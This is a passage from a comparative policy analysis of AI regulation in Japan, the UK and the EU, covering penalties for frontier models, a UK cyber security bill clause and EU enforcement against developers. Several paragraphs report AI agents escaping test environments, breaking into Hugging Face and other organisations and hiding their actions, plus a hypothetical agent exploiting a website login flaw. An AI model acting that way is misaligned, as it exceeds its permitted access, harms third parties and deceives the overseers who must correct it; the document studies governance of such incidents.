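The government is also relaxing sector rules. An expert panel that first met on 24 November is examining which of the tasks reserved for licensed professionals AI may do, and who is liable when an AI agent places an order over its user's budget (日本時事新聞, *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か 政府の専門調査会が初会合、資格業務の線引きも論点*, 2026). Another council is considering how to remove obstacles to AI and driverless vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*).

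### Requests to companies

The government has made two prominent requests to AI companies since the Act passed, both to American ones.

In October 2025 the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright with Sora 2, a video generator that people were using to make clips of well-known anime characters. OpenAI promised rights holders more control over their characters. But its chief executive had announced this a week before the request became public, and American film studios were also complaining.

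The second request concerned X's chatbot Grok, which users had asked for sexualised images of real people. On 16 January 2026 the economic security minister, Kimi Onoda, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements but received no response (Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026)). Officials also sent X written questions about how it prevented such images. Onoda threatened legal measures if nothing improved.

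X had announced worldwide limits on editing images of real people two days earlier. By then Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok, and Canada, California, France and the EU were investigating (Invezz, *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide*, 2026). Japan's request therefore explains little of what X did.

A government working group wrote in November that some businesses had also not cooperated with less publicized investigations under Article 16. It did not name the businesses or describe the investigations.

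### Penalties for the most capable AI

That working group began reviewing the Act on 28 October 2026. Three of its seven members, including Tonomura and Okada, had written the ruling party's draft in 2024. Some members said Article 16 worked in some respects but not in others, according to the 日本時事新聞 report *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). They also worried that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only domestic companies.

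The group divided AI by capability and by type of risk, and recommended new binding rules for only one combination: highly capable AI and severe risks, such as cyberattacks, chemical or biological terrorism, and unexpected behaviour by the AI itself. Everything else, including the hiring tool, stays under existing law and guidance. Its outline of 18 November has five parts, as set out in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026):

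- providers must take safety measures against these risks;
- they must report serious harm and answer official requests for information;
- the government can recommend safety measures and then order them;
- penalties apply to providers that break the reporting duty or disobey an order;
- Japan's AI Safety Institute gets a larger role.

The outline calls the penalties "indirect". A company that neglects safety can be punished only if it then defies the government. Equality law already works in much the same way, so officials and Japanese companies are familiar with this approach. The AI law would cover overseas providers if people in Japan use their AI to a certain extent.

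The group heard from six companies. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules for the developers of the most advanced models. Google asked the government not to impose duties before release and to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted services run from abroad to follow the same rules as domestic ones.

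On 27 November the government presented the outline of a bill, which it intends to finalise soon and submit to the Diet (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies that disobey orders could face fines of up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and individuals up to a year in prison. The bill would set binding rules for frontier models, but the group had not settled how capable a model must be to fall under them, a question of definition that the 2025 Act avoided.

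### Do companies comply without fines?

Supporters of the 2025 approach can cite the case of Recruit Career, which ran a job site for students. In 2019 it sold employers scores that predicted which applicants would turn down an offer. The privacy regulator began asking questions, newspapers reported on the scores, and the company scrapped the service within days. The regulator issued its formal recommendation about three weeks later and imposed no fine. The company had a strong reason to act quickly because it depended on the trust of students and employers.

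Publicly naming businesses is less reliable when their customers don't mind. In April 2020 Osaka named gambling parlours that had stayed open despite a request to close during the pandemic, and customers queued outside some of them. The Diet added fines to the pandemic law in February 2021. The labour ministry had the power to name employers under equality law from 1999 but did not use it until 2015. Employers may have complied before being named, or officials may have been reluctant to use the power.

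The objection that persuasion works better on domestic companies is plausible, because they deal with ministries for decades and often need licences, subsidies or public contracts. X's silence fits this account. But companies' responses do not divide neatly by nationality. ABEJA, a Japanese company whose chief executive sits on the working group, gave rights holders the same refusal as Google did. Foreign organisations also report voluntarily on how they follow the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency, although reporting on oneself is easier than withdrawing a product. Of the 19 organisations in the first round of reports, 12 were not Japanese companies.

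Penalties would not remove the difference either. A fine of 100 million yen is small for the largest developers, and Britain's long dispute with Clearview AI shows how slowly an order against a foreign company can take effect. The duty to answer questions may matter more than the fine.

The refusals by unnamed companies show that a request alone sometimes fails. They do not show whether publicity would help, because the government did not publish the names. To find out, the government could publish every Article 16 request with the company's home country, the date of its answer and what it changed. The most informative cases would be those in which, unlike the Grok case, no other country was threatening a penalty at the same time. Officials would also need to test the product before and after the request, since a company can reply without changing it.

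If the amendment passes, it will provide a second test. The same developers will have received requests before and after penalties apply, while companies below the threshold remain under the old system. If foreign developers start to answer and companies below the threshold behave as before, the objection was right. If both groups answer more often, the cause is more likely something else, such as wider public alarm about AI.

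## Adding powers to a sectoral system: the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI law, unlike Japan, which has one without penalties and plans to add them for the most capable AI. In 2023 the UK decided to leave AI to its existing regulators, and politicians have argued ever since about whether to add central powers over the strongest models. In October 2026 the government included a limited version of those powers in a cyber security bill.

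### Five principles without a statute

The Conservative government set out the sectoral approach in March 2023 in a white paper, a policy document that often comes before a bill, but no bill followed. The paper gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by the House of Commons science committee, lists the principles, and the table applies them to the hiring tool that ranks women lower.

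| Principle | What it asks for | Law that can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | The tool works reliably and keeps applicants' data safe | Data protection law, for the data |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Applicants can learn that a program ranked them, and roughly how | Data protection law |
| Fairness | Women and men with equal qualifications get equal scores | Equality Act 2010 |
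| Accountability and governance | A named person at the bank answers for the tool | Financial regulators' rules on senior managers |
| Contestability and redress | A rejected woman can challenge the decision | Data protection law and the employment tribunal |

The principles have no legal force of their own, so a regulator can act on one only if an existing law gives it the power. None of the laws in the table requires the developer to test the tool for bias before selling it. In the white paper, the government said it expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles after a trial period, but no government has introduced one.

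The case for this approach is that most risks depend on context. A witness told a parliamentary committee that using a language model to write poetry carries different risks from using it to recommend medical treatment, and that existing regulators may be best placed to design any new rules (UK Parliament). Lord Harper, a member of the government that wrote the white paper, still defends the approach. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, he said that regulators should balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation, and he opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

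This argument is good for hiring tools and medical software but much weaker for the models they are built on, which have no context of use until someone builds a product with them.

### The promise to regulate the strongest models

The Conservative government had partly accepted this by February 2024, when it replied to the consultation on its white paper. According to Computer Weekly, the government said it would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful systems, because voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". The reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, also claimed that the UK government was the first to formally publish an assessment of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

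*Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the UK government's conditions for passing an AI law. The government would legislate if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, existing legal powers could not do the job, it lacked confidence that companies would carry out voluntary measures, and it had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks. The firm compared this to a promise to act tomorrow.

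None of the conditions had a number or a date, so nobody could show that they had been met. The science committee asked the government to say which criteria would trigger a law, such as a model's test results or the computing power used to train it, and to report to Parliament every three months. According to Rough, in the summer of 2026 AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took steps to hide what they had done. With agreed criteria, Parliament could have asked whether the incident was serious enough to require a law.

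Labour went further than the Conservatives, promising binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto. Its new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the law would turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the AI Security Institute more independent of ministers. By June 2025 the press had reported a delay of at least a year, because ministers wanted one larger bill that also dealt with copyright. Canada's AI bill had just died after a similar decision to combine it with privacy reform.

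No AI bill appeared, and in 2026 the government dropped the idea of compulsory testing. According to Constantin, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds said on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Disagreement inside the government probably contributed. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes ministers struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

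### The measures of October 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place in cabinet. On 12 October Narayan announced his plans in a speech and a written statement to Parliament.

Most of the measures needed no legislation. Narayan extended a programme in which government teams had used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the state's own software. He told Parliament that two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments. He also announced work on a specialist team for serious incidents involving AI agents, and on ways for outsiders to verify what developers say about how they built and tested a system.

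In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the AI Security Institute's work with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until the state employed inspectors who could enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for funding expertise, but it also supports his critics, because the 1833 Act gave its four inspectors the right to enter a factory, and the institute has no equivalent right over a developer.

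Only one of the plans would create legal powers. The government would strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with serious incidents, near misses and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight.

#### What the amendment would allow

The bill, introduced in November 2025, updates rules from 2018 on the computer systems behind essential services, mainly energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. It adds data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT. A regulator can also designate a supplier as critical if a failure there could disrupt an essential service and seriously affect the economy or society. Organisations covered by the bill must protect their systems and report serious incidents, with a first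 notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. The highest fine is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The government tabled its AI clause on 19 October. According to Smith, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refuse. She writes that if an energy company or data centre uses a model, the bill could cover the model and its developer as a critical supplier.

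Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to schedule its pumps. The agent runs on an American developer's model, and it changes pressure settings without permission.

1. The water company reports the incident to its regulator, as the bill requires even without the new clause.
2. The regulator examines the company's security. The company can hand over its own records, but it may know very little about the model.
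3. Under the new clause, the government could go to the developer, ask what happened, and test the model or make the developer test it.
4. If the developer refused, the government could apply sanctions.

The third step matters most because it would give the British state a power over model developers that the AI Security Institute has never had. That power would probably work against an American company with offices and customers in London, but it would be much harder to use if the water company had downloaded an open-weight model from a Chinese developer with which it had no contract.

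Ministers have left the details to secondary legislation, which they will write after consulting industry. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said how compulsory reporting works will depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the rules define an incident. She added that reporting helps only if companies watch what their agents do. For example, it took months for anyone to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent's activity in an Australian government health portal.

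The bill would also allow information to be shared abroad only with partners in the EEA, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper. Norway and Canada would therefore qualify, but Japan and Singapore would not.

#### Why it stops at essential services

The first reason is procedural, since an amendment has to be relevant to the bill it changes. This bill is about the security of essential services, so a clause on recruitment software would not have fitted. The narrow scope is also easier to defend, because most people accept that the state may investigate after a hospital or a water supply fails.

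This regime does not cover the bank with the biased hiring tool. Banks have their own financial regulators, so the 2018 rules left them out, and a biased shortlist is not a security incident in any case. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham acknowledged the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

#### Progress through Parliament

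The bill had already reached the House of Lords, the second chamber to consider it, when Narayan made his statement. The government tabled the clause at the last stage that allows substantial changes, and Smith expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Business Quarter still described the legislation as a bill on 2 December. Before the bill can become law, the Commons has to agree to any changes the Lords make.

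Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair. Canada's industry committee had more than a year to examine the country's AI bill, though it didn't finish, while the British clause reached Parliament a week before its main debate. Members can examine the secondary legislation later, but they must normally accept or reject it as a whole.

### The case for an AI bill and a regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September, before the cyber amendment. It had worked on the subject since July 2025, held ten oral evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. The committee was mostly concerned with harms that are already happening. It heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

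The committee's central argument is that the duty to prevent harm should rest with whoever is best able to prevent it. Large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and money and are less able to find faults.

The report divides the problems with existing law into three stages, which fit the hiring tool closely.

- **Before use.** Nobody checks how the developer designed the tool, and regulators rarely test such products before sale.
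- **During use.** The candidate may not know that a program ranked her. If she finds out, she will struggle to show what caused her low score, and a recruiter who simply accepts the ranking gives her little protection.
- **After harm.** It is uncertain who is liable, and the same fault may by then have affected applicants at dozens of employers.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on emotion inference, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). Emotion inference is the use of AI to guess what people feel, for example from a face or a voice. The committee's report also covers prior approval for high-risk activities, transparency and automated decisions. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex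 Sobel, called for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules.

Business Quarter reports that the government replied on 20 November and emphasised the continuing role of specialist regulators, but a joint letter from the Open Rights Group on 1 December still treated the reply as overdue. The government has a reasonable point about expertise, since a new regulator would know less about medicine than the medicines regulator and would probably compete with it for specialists. But the reply does not solve the committee's main problem, which is that most specialist regulators have no power to make a developer test a hiring tool.

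Without creating a new body, Parliament could pass a short act requiring anyone who sells software for recruitment, lending or similar decisions to test it for discrimination and give the results to customers and regulators. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would still need more money to use those results, as its chair has told the committee.

Prior approval would be the hardest recommendation to carry out. Suppose companies submitted a modest 500 high-risk products a year and each took three specialists one month to assess. The work would occupy 125 specialists full time, and the whole AI Security Institute has just over 100. The EU lets developers of hiring tools assess their own products, and a British law would probably have to do the same for most products.

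### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began with the most powerful AI models. Its inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to their evidence, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The first report in a series, *Guardrails for growth*, came out five weeks later.

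The committee praises the AI Security Institute but adds that, under voluntary cooperation, no one has to act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee believes a government that answers to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept.

The table lists the committee's ten gaps. The last column compares each with the cyber clause as Smith describes it, so the secondary legislation could change some entries.

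| Gap | What it means in practice | Would the cyber clause help? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Nobody has decided how dangerous a model may be before the state steps in | No |
| Legal power to access models | The institute sees a model only if the developer agrees | Partly, for suppliers of essential services |
| Independent checks on safety claims | A developer can publish its own results without an outside check | Partly, for the same suppliers |
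| Controls on training, internal use and containment | A company can run a powerful unreleased model on its own computers | Hardly, since an unreleased model usually supplies no essential service |
| Safety evidence before release | A developer can release first and study the risks afterwards | Possibly, if ministers require tests in advance |
| Compulsory incident reports | Most developers decide for themselves whether to tell the government | Yes, around essential services |
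| Power to restrict or halt deployment | No authority can order a dangerous model off the market for that reason alone | Unclear |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it | No |
| Liability and redress | Victims may not know whom to sue, or may not have a claim | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An employee who warns about a model risks their career | No |

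The clause therefore helps most with access and incident reports, and only for part of the economy. It would do little about an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because the model was still in internal testing and the victim does not obviously provide an essential service in Britain.

Like the committee, which supports a power to halt deployment, peers called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. A company could easily obey an order to switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but the order would be almost useless against an open-weight model with thousands of copies. If hospitals have come to depend on a model, switching it off might also disrupt them more than the fault that prompted the order. Any such power therefore needs a plan for how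 essential services will cope after a shutdown.

#### Why the committee wants five approaches at once

The committee's five approaches are easier to understand with an example. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers and steals patients' records.

- Targeted rules would make the hospital, and perhaps the developer, report the attack.
- A statutory duty to prevent harm would let a regulator ask why the chatbot's safeguards failed.
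- A digital rights framework would give the patients a remedy.
- A criminal offence of misusing a model would apply to the attacker.
- An international convention would help if the developer or the attacker were abroad.

Each option covers something the others miss. The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious domestically. Britain has long experience of this kind of law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes employers do what is reasonably practicable to keep people safe and leaves much of the detail to regulators. A general duty avoids the problem that held up Canada's bill, which was that members of Parliament could not tell which systems it covered. But a developer may not know whether it has done enough until a regulator or court decides.

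The committee also argues that the economic gains from safety would cover its cost. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to the economy each year, and says that the full benefit will come only if people trust the technology. Narayan makes a similar argument about trust in evidence published by the UK Parliament. However, the estimates do not measure how much of the gain depends on regulation.

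The report recommends a government strategy that explains how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. This would be useful even if ministers rejected every other recommendation, because the relevant powers are now spread across the cyber bill, the Crime and Policing Act, whose AI powers are unused, and a dozen or so regulators.

### Does copyright already keep training out of Britain?

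One argument against a law on training frontier models is that copyright already prevents companies from training them in Britain. Since 2014, British law has allowed people to copy works for computer analysis without a licence, but only for non-commercial research. A company that copied millions of books and web pages onto British computers to train a commercial model would therefore probably infringe copyright. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its training claim during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK.

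The legal point about copyright is mostly correct, but it doesn't make a safety law unnecessary. A company can train lawfully on works it has licensed. Much of the work that makes a model more capable happens after the first stage of training, such as rewarding it for solving programming problems, and this may involve few protected works. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters can also develop a model using computers abroad. Copyright law doesn't govern how existing models are contained.

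The copyright barrier to AI training may not last either. In December 2024 the government consulted on an exception that would let companies train AI on copyright works unless the owners objected. If Parliament adopted such an exception for economic reasons, it would also end any safety policy that relied on copyright.

### International agreement first

On 30 November Burnham explained the government's priorities to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees and questions the prime minister. He indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, Business Quarter reports. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. It would cover four subjects:

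- effective human oversight of AI systems;
- openness by developers, including reports of incidents;
- independent evaluation of risks;
- directing the technology towards beneficial uses.

The government is particularly worried about AI that helps build the next generation of AI with less and less human involvement. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on the subject. The government has not set a date for an AI bill.

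The argument for this order is that a national law cannot stop a foreign developer from releasing a model worldwide. Narayan said in his speech that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China are members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) agrees that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but says it needs the support of those two countries.

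That is a serious condition because the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so one large member can weaken the text or ignore it afterwards. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The G20 summit is also most of a year away, and Burnham acknowledged that governments may have to introduce safeguards before then.

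Even if the G20 agrees on incident reports and independent evaluation, Britain will still need legal powers to require them from developers. Parliament could grant those powers now and let ministers bring them into force after the summit, as many British acts allow. Developers would know the terms in advance, and British negotiators could point to a finished law. The main disadvantage is that ministers might never bring the powers into force.

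Closing several of the ten gaps hardly depends on other countries. Parliament can protect a whistleblower in a London office, or let a British patient claim compensation from a British hospital's supplier, without agreement from the United States or China. The committee also supports an international convention, and has called for evidence on how Britain could use its presidency to secure one. It differs from the government mainly on what to do until then.

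### Would a law cost Britain access?

Constantin reports that Reynolds defended his fear of losing access to the best models by saying that rules with nobody to regulate are as bad as having all the players and no rules. Smith makes a security case for keeping access, arguing that British companies depend on American and Chinese models, which also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Her example is a flaw that somebody found with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites.

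Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU had the AI Act while Britain had no law on frontier AI, but other laws, such as those on privacy and competition, probably explain part of the difference. Four more delayed or withheld models in every 100 is a real loss, but it is far from cutting a country off from new models. A British duty to test every model before release could cause longer delays than the EU's rules, however, so these figures are better evidence about moderate duties than about strict ones.

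Avoiding legislation has not guaranteed access either. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing such models before the AI Security Institute resumed its tests in the autumn. These tests can show the government what the models are capable of before criminals find out. The institute recently found, for example, that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours.

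If Parliament made testing before release compulsory, the law could let developers use results from tests they had already done with the American institute. That would remove much of the delay, but Britain would rely on another government's view of what is safe.

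## Testing each approach on general-purpose models

Most of the cases so far involved one product, one customer and one regulator. General-purpose models don't fit that pattern because companies build the same model into products for many fields.

Suppose an American developer has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) and rents it out over the internet. Software companies in one of the six countries have built it into three products: a triage tool that ranks a hospital's emergency patients by urgency, an assistant that helps a bank judge loan applications, and a filter that sorts candidates for a recruiter. The developer also sells an agent built on the same model.

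The developer updates the model, and the new version treats text with spelling mistakes as less reliable. People who write the local language badly drop down the hospital's queue, get more refusals from the bank and disappear from the recruiter's lists. Later, a market researcher asks the agent to collect figures from a city library's website. The agent reaches a login page, finds a flaw in the site and uses it to break in.

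### Why these models are the hard case

The spelling fault reaches the hospital, the bank and the recruiter on the same night, although none of them installed anything. Nobody compares the three organisations' figures, as in the Swiss example of banks and landlords.

None of them can inspect the model either, because the developer keeps the training data and the model's files. They send it text and receive text back. The triage company can test its own product on sample patients, but it would need to know that there had been an update and think to try misspelt messages.

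The contracts then leave most of the cost with the customers. Developers commonly supply a model "as is" and cap compensation at a year's fees. If the triage company pays 60,000 francs a year for the model and owes an injured patient two million, it can recover 60,000 at most. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects to this practice in Britain.

The break-in is harder still because it belongs to no sector. The researcher gave a lawful instruction, and computer crime laws generally require a person who meant to gain unauthorised access. If the agent had escaped during the developer's own tests, there wouldn't even have been a customer. That happened at two companies in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face and a Claude model being tested at Anthropic reached the internet and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic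 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The EU's duties for developers

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has two tiers of duties. The lower tier covers every such model. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Specialised models for tasks such as transcription or weather forecasting don't count, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Since August 2025 developers have had to:

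- keep technical documents about the model up to date;
- give information to companies that build the model into their products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The second duty would help the triage company, which could at least read what the developer knows about the model's limits.

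The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the American model took three times that many. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, defines systemic risk broadly, covering large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

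Adapting a model rarely shifts these duties to the company that adapts it. A company that retrains a model becomes its legal developer only if the retraining takes more than a third as many operations as the original training. The triage company would need 10²⁵ operations to reach that threshold, while a typical adjustment might use 10²¹, or about 0.003% of the operations used in the original training.

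Suppose the American company sells its model only in Switzerland, and a Zurich company builds it into a hiring filter that it sells in Vienna. Under the guidelines, the model counts as on the EU market, and the American company must meet the duties. But if the American company has expressly excluded use in the EU, the Zurich company must meet the duties for a model it cannot inspect. Software companies in all six countries should check their contracts for such an exclusion.

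#### The code of practice

The Act states these duties briefly, and a code of practice from July 2025 fills in the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and doesn't prove compliance, but the Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, and it may reduce their fines. Other developers have to show compliance by their own means and can expect closer scrutiny. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but Meta refused in July 2025.

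The code also requires signatories to decide who oversees a risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who checks that the system works (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). After the library break-in, the Commission could ask which manager owned the risk of an agent getting past a login page.

The code deals less well with the spelling fault. Its safety chapter requires developers to analyse four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It leaves them much more discretion over other risks, including unfair treatment. A fault that denies thousands of people a loan or an interview could therefore go unnoticed even in the EU's strictest tier.

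### Weaknesses of the 10²⁵ threshold

The great advantage of a threshold based on computing power is that developers can apply it before the model exists, which gives them more warning than any test of the model's abilities could. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes, citing the Act's preamble, that training takes long planning and a large reserve of computing power, so developers know in advance whether they will cross the threshold.

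The EU's regulatory threshold for AI models dates from 2023, when few models came near it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety in the office, which supervises developers, or one person per model if 40 models pass the threshold.

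The Commission has a legal duty to update the threshold when necessary, and can do so without amending the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission's research centre published an external study of the question, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the American developer would no longer have to report the library break-in, unless the Commission designated the model individually.

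The computing power used to train a model is also an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, warns that computing power may soon become a poor proxy for risk. Developers can make models more capable with little extra computing power for training, for example by training a small model on a stronger model's answers or letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it.

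The counting rules can also produce odd results. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations on text that another of its models used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to write. The Commission counts both, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold. If the developer had downloaded the same text from a public collection, the 3 × 10²⁴ operations would not count and the model would stay below the threshold. The guidelines also accept estimates within 30%, so a developer that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith.

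Nobody outside the company measures any of this. An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, whose signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Act tries to correct errors on both sides of its threshold. A developer above it can argue that its model is harmless, though its duties continue during the review, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that this makes systemic risk a flexible legal category that stands in for uncertainty about what these models may do. That description is fair, but the Commission needs some flexibility, because a fixed list of dangers written in 2023 would probably have left out agents.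 This flexibility leaves developers near the threshold unsure how the Commission will treat them.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls the Act's enforcement a hybrid because national authorities supervise products while the Commission alone supervises models. The Commission's AI Office has had full powers over developers since 2 August 2026 and can escalate enforcement in steps.

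1. It talks to the developer. The office regards these technical discussions as its first choice.
2. It demands documents and other information under Article 91. A formal request has to give its purpose and a deadline, and mention the fines for misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.
3. It tests the model, or appoints independent experts to do so, under Article 92.
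4. It asks the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows a demand to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.
5. It fines the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

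The Act calls the second and fourth steps "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

Others can also bring a problem to the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide to enforcement. A company that builds the model into its product can file a complaint. A national authority that cannot proceed because it lacks information about the model can get it from the AI Office or ask the Commission to use its powers. A panel of independent scientists can issue an alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

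In an EU country, the triage company could therefore report that its results had changed overnight, and the Commission could demand the developer's records of the update. These are the EU's best ways of dealing with the spelling fault. The strict duties on the three products themselves will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then national authorities have less reason to open their own investigations.

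#### August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The formal requests covered protection against theft, outside testers' access, and how companies monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many companies had published little or nothing about their training data.

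The escapes from testing then became the main subject. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk, the AI Office asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

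On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies. There is no public record so far of the Commission ordering a model test, compelling a correction or imposing a fine, though it is too early to expect many such actions. But the Commission has obtained answers from two American companies under threat of a fine, which no authority in the six countries could do about a model's safety.

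#### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act excludes models that companies use only for research and development before putting them on the market, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in its guide *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Constantin reports that lawyers argued in October that this exclusion puts testing outside the Act's scope.

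The opposing argument is based on the guidelines, under which the developer of a model that counts as general-purpose has duties from the start of training, including assessing risks. On this view, a company could break the Act by planning an internal test carelessly, even if the harm occurs before release. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg much the same.

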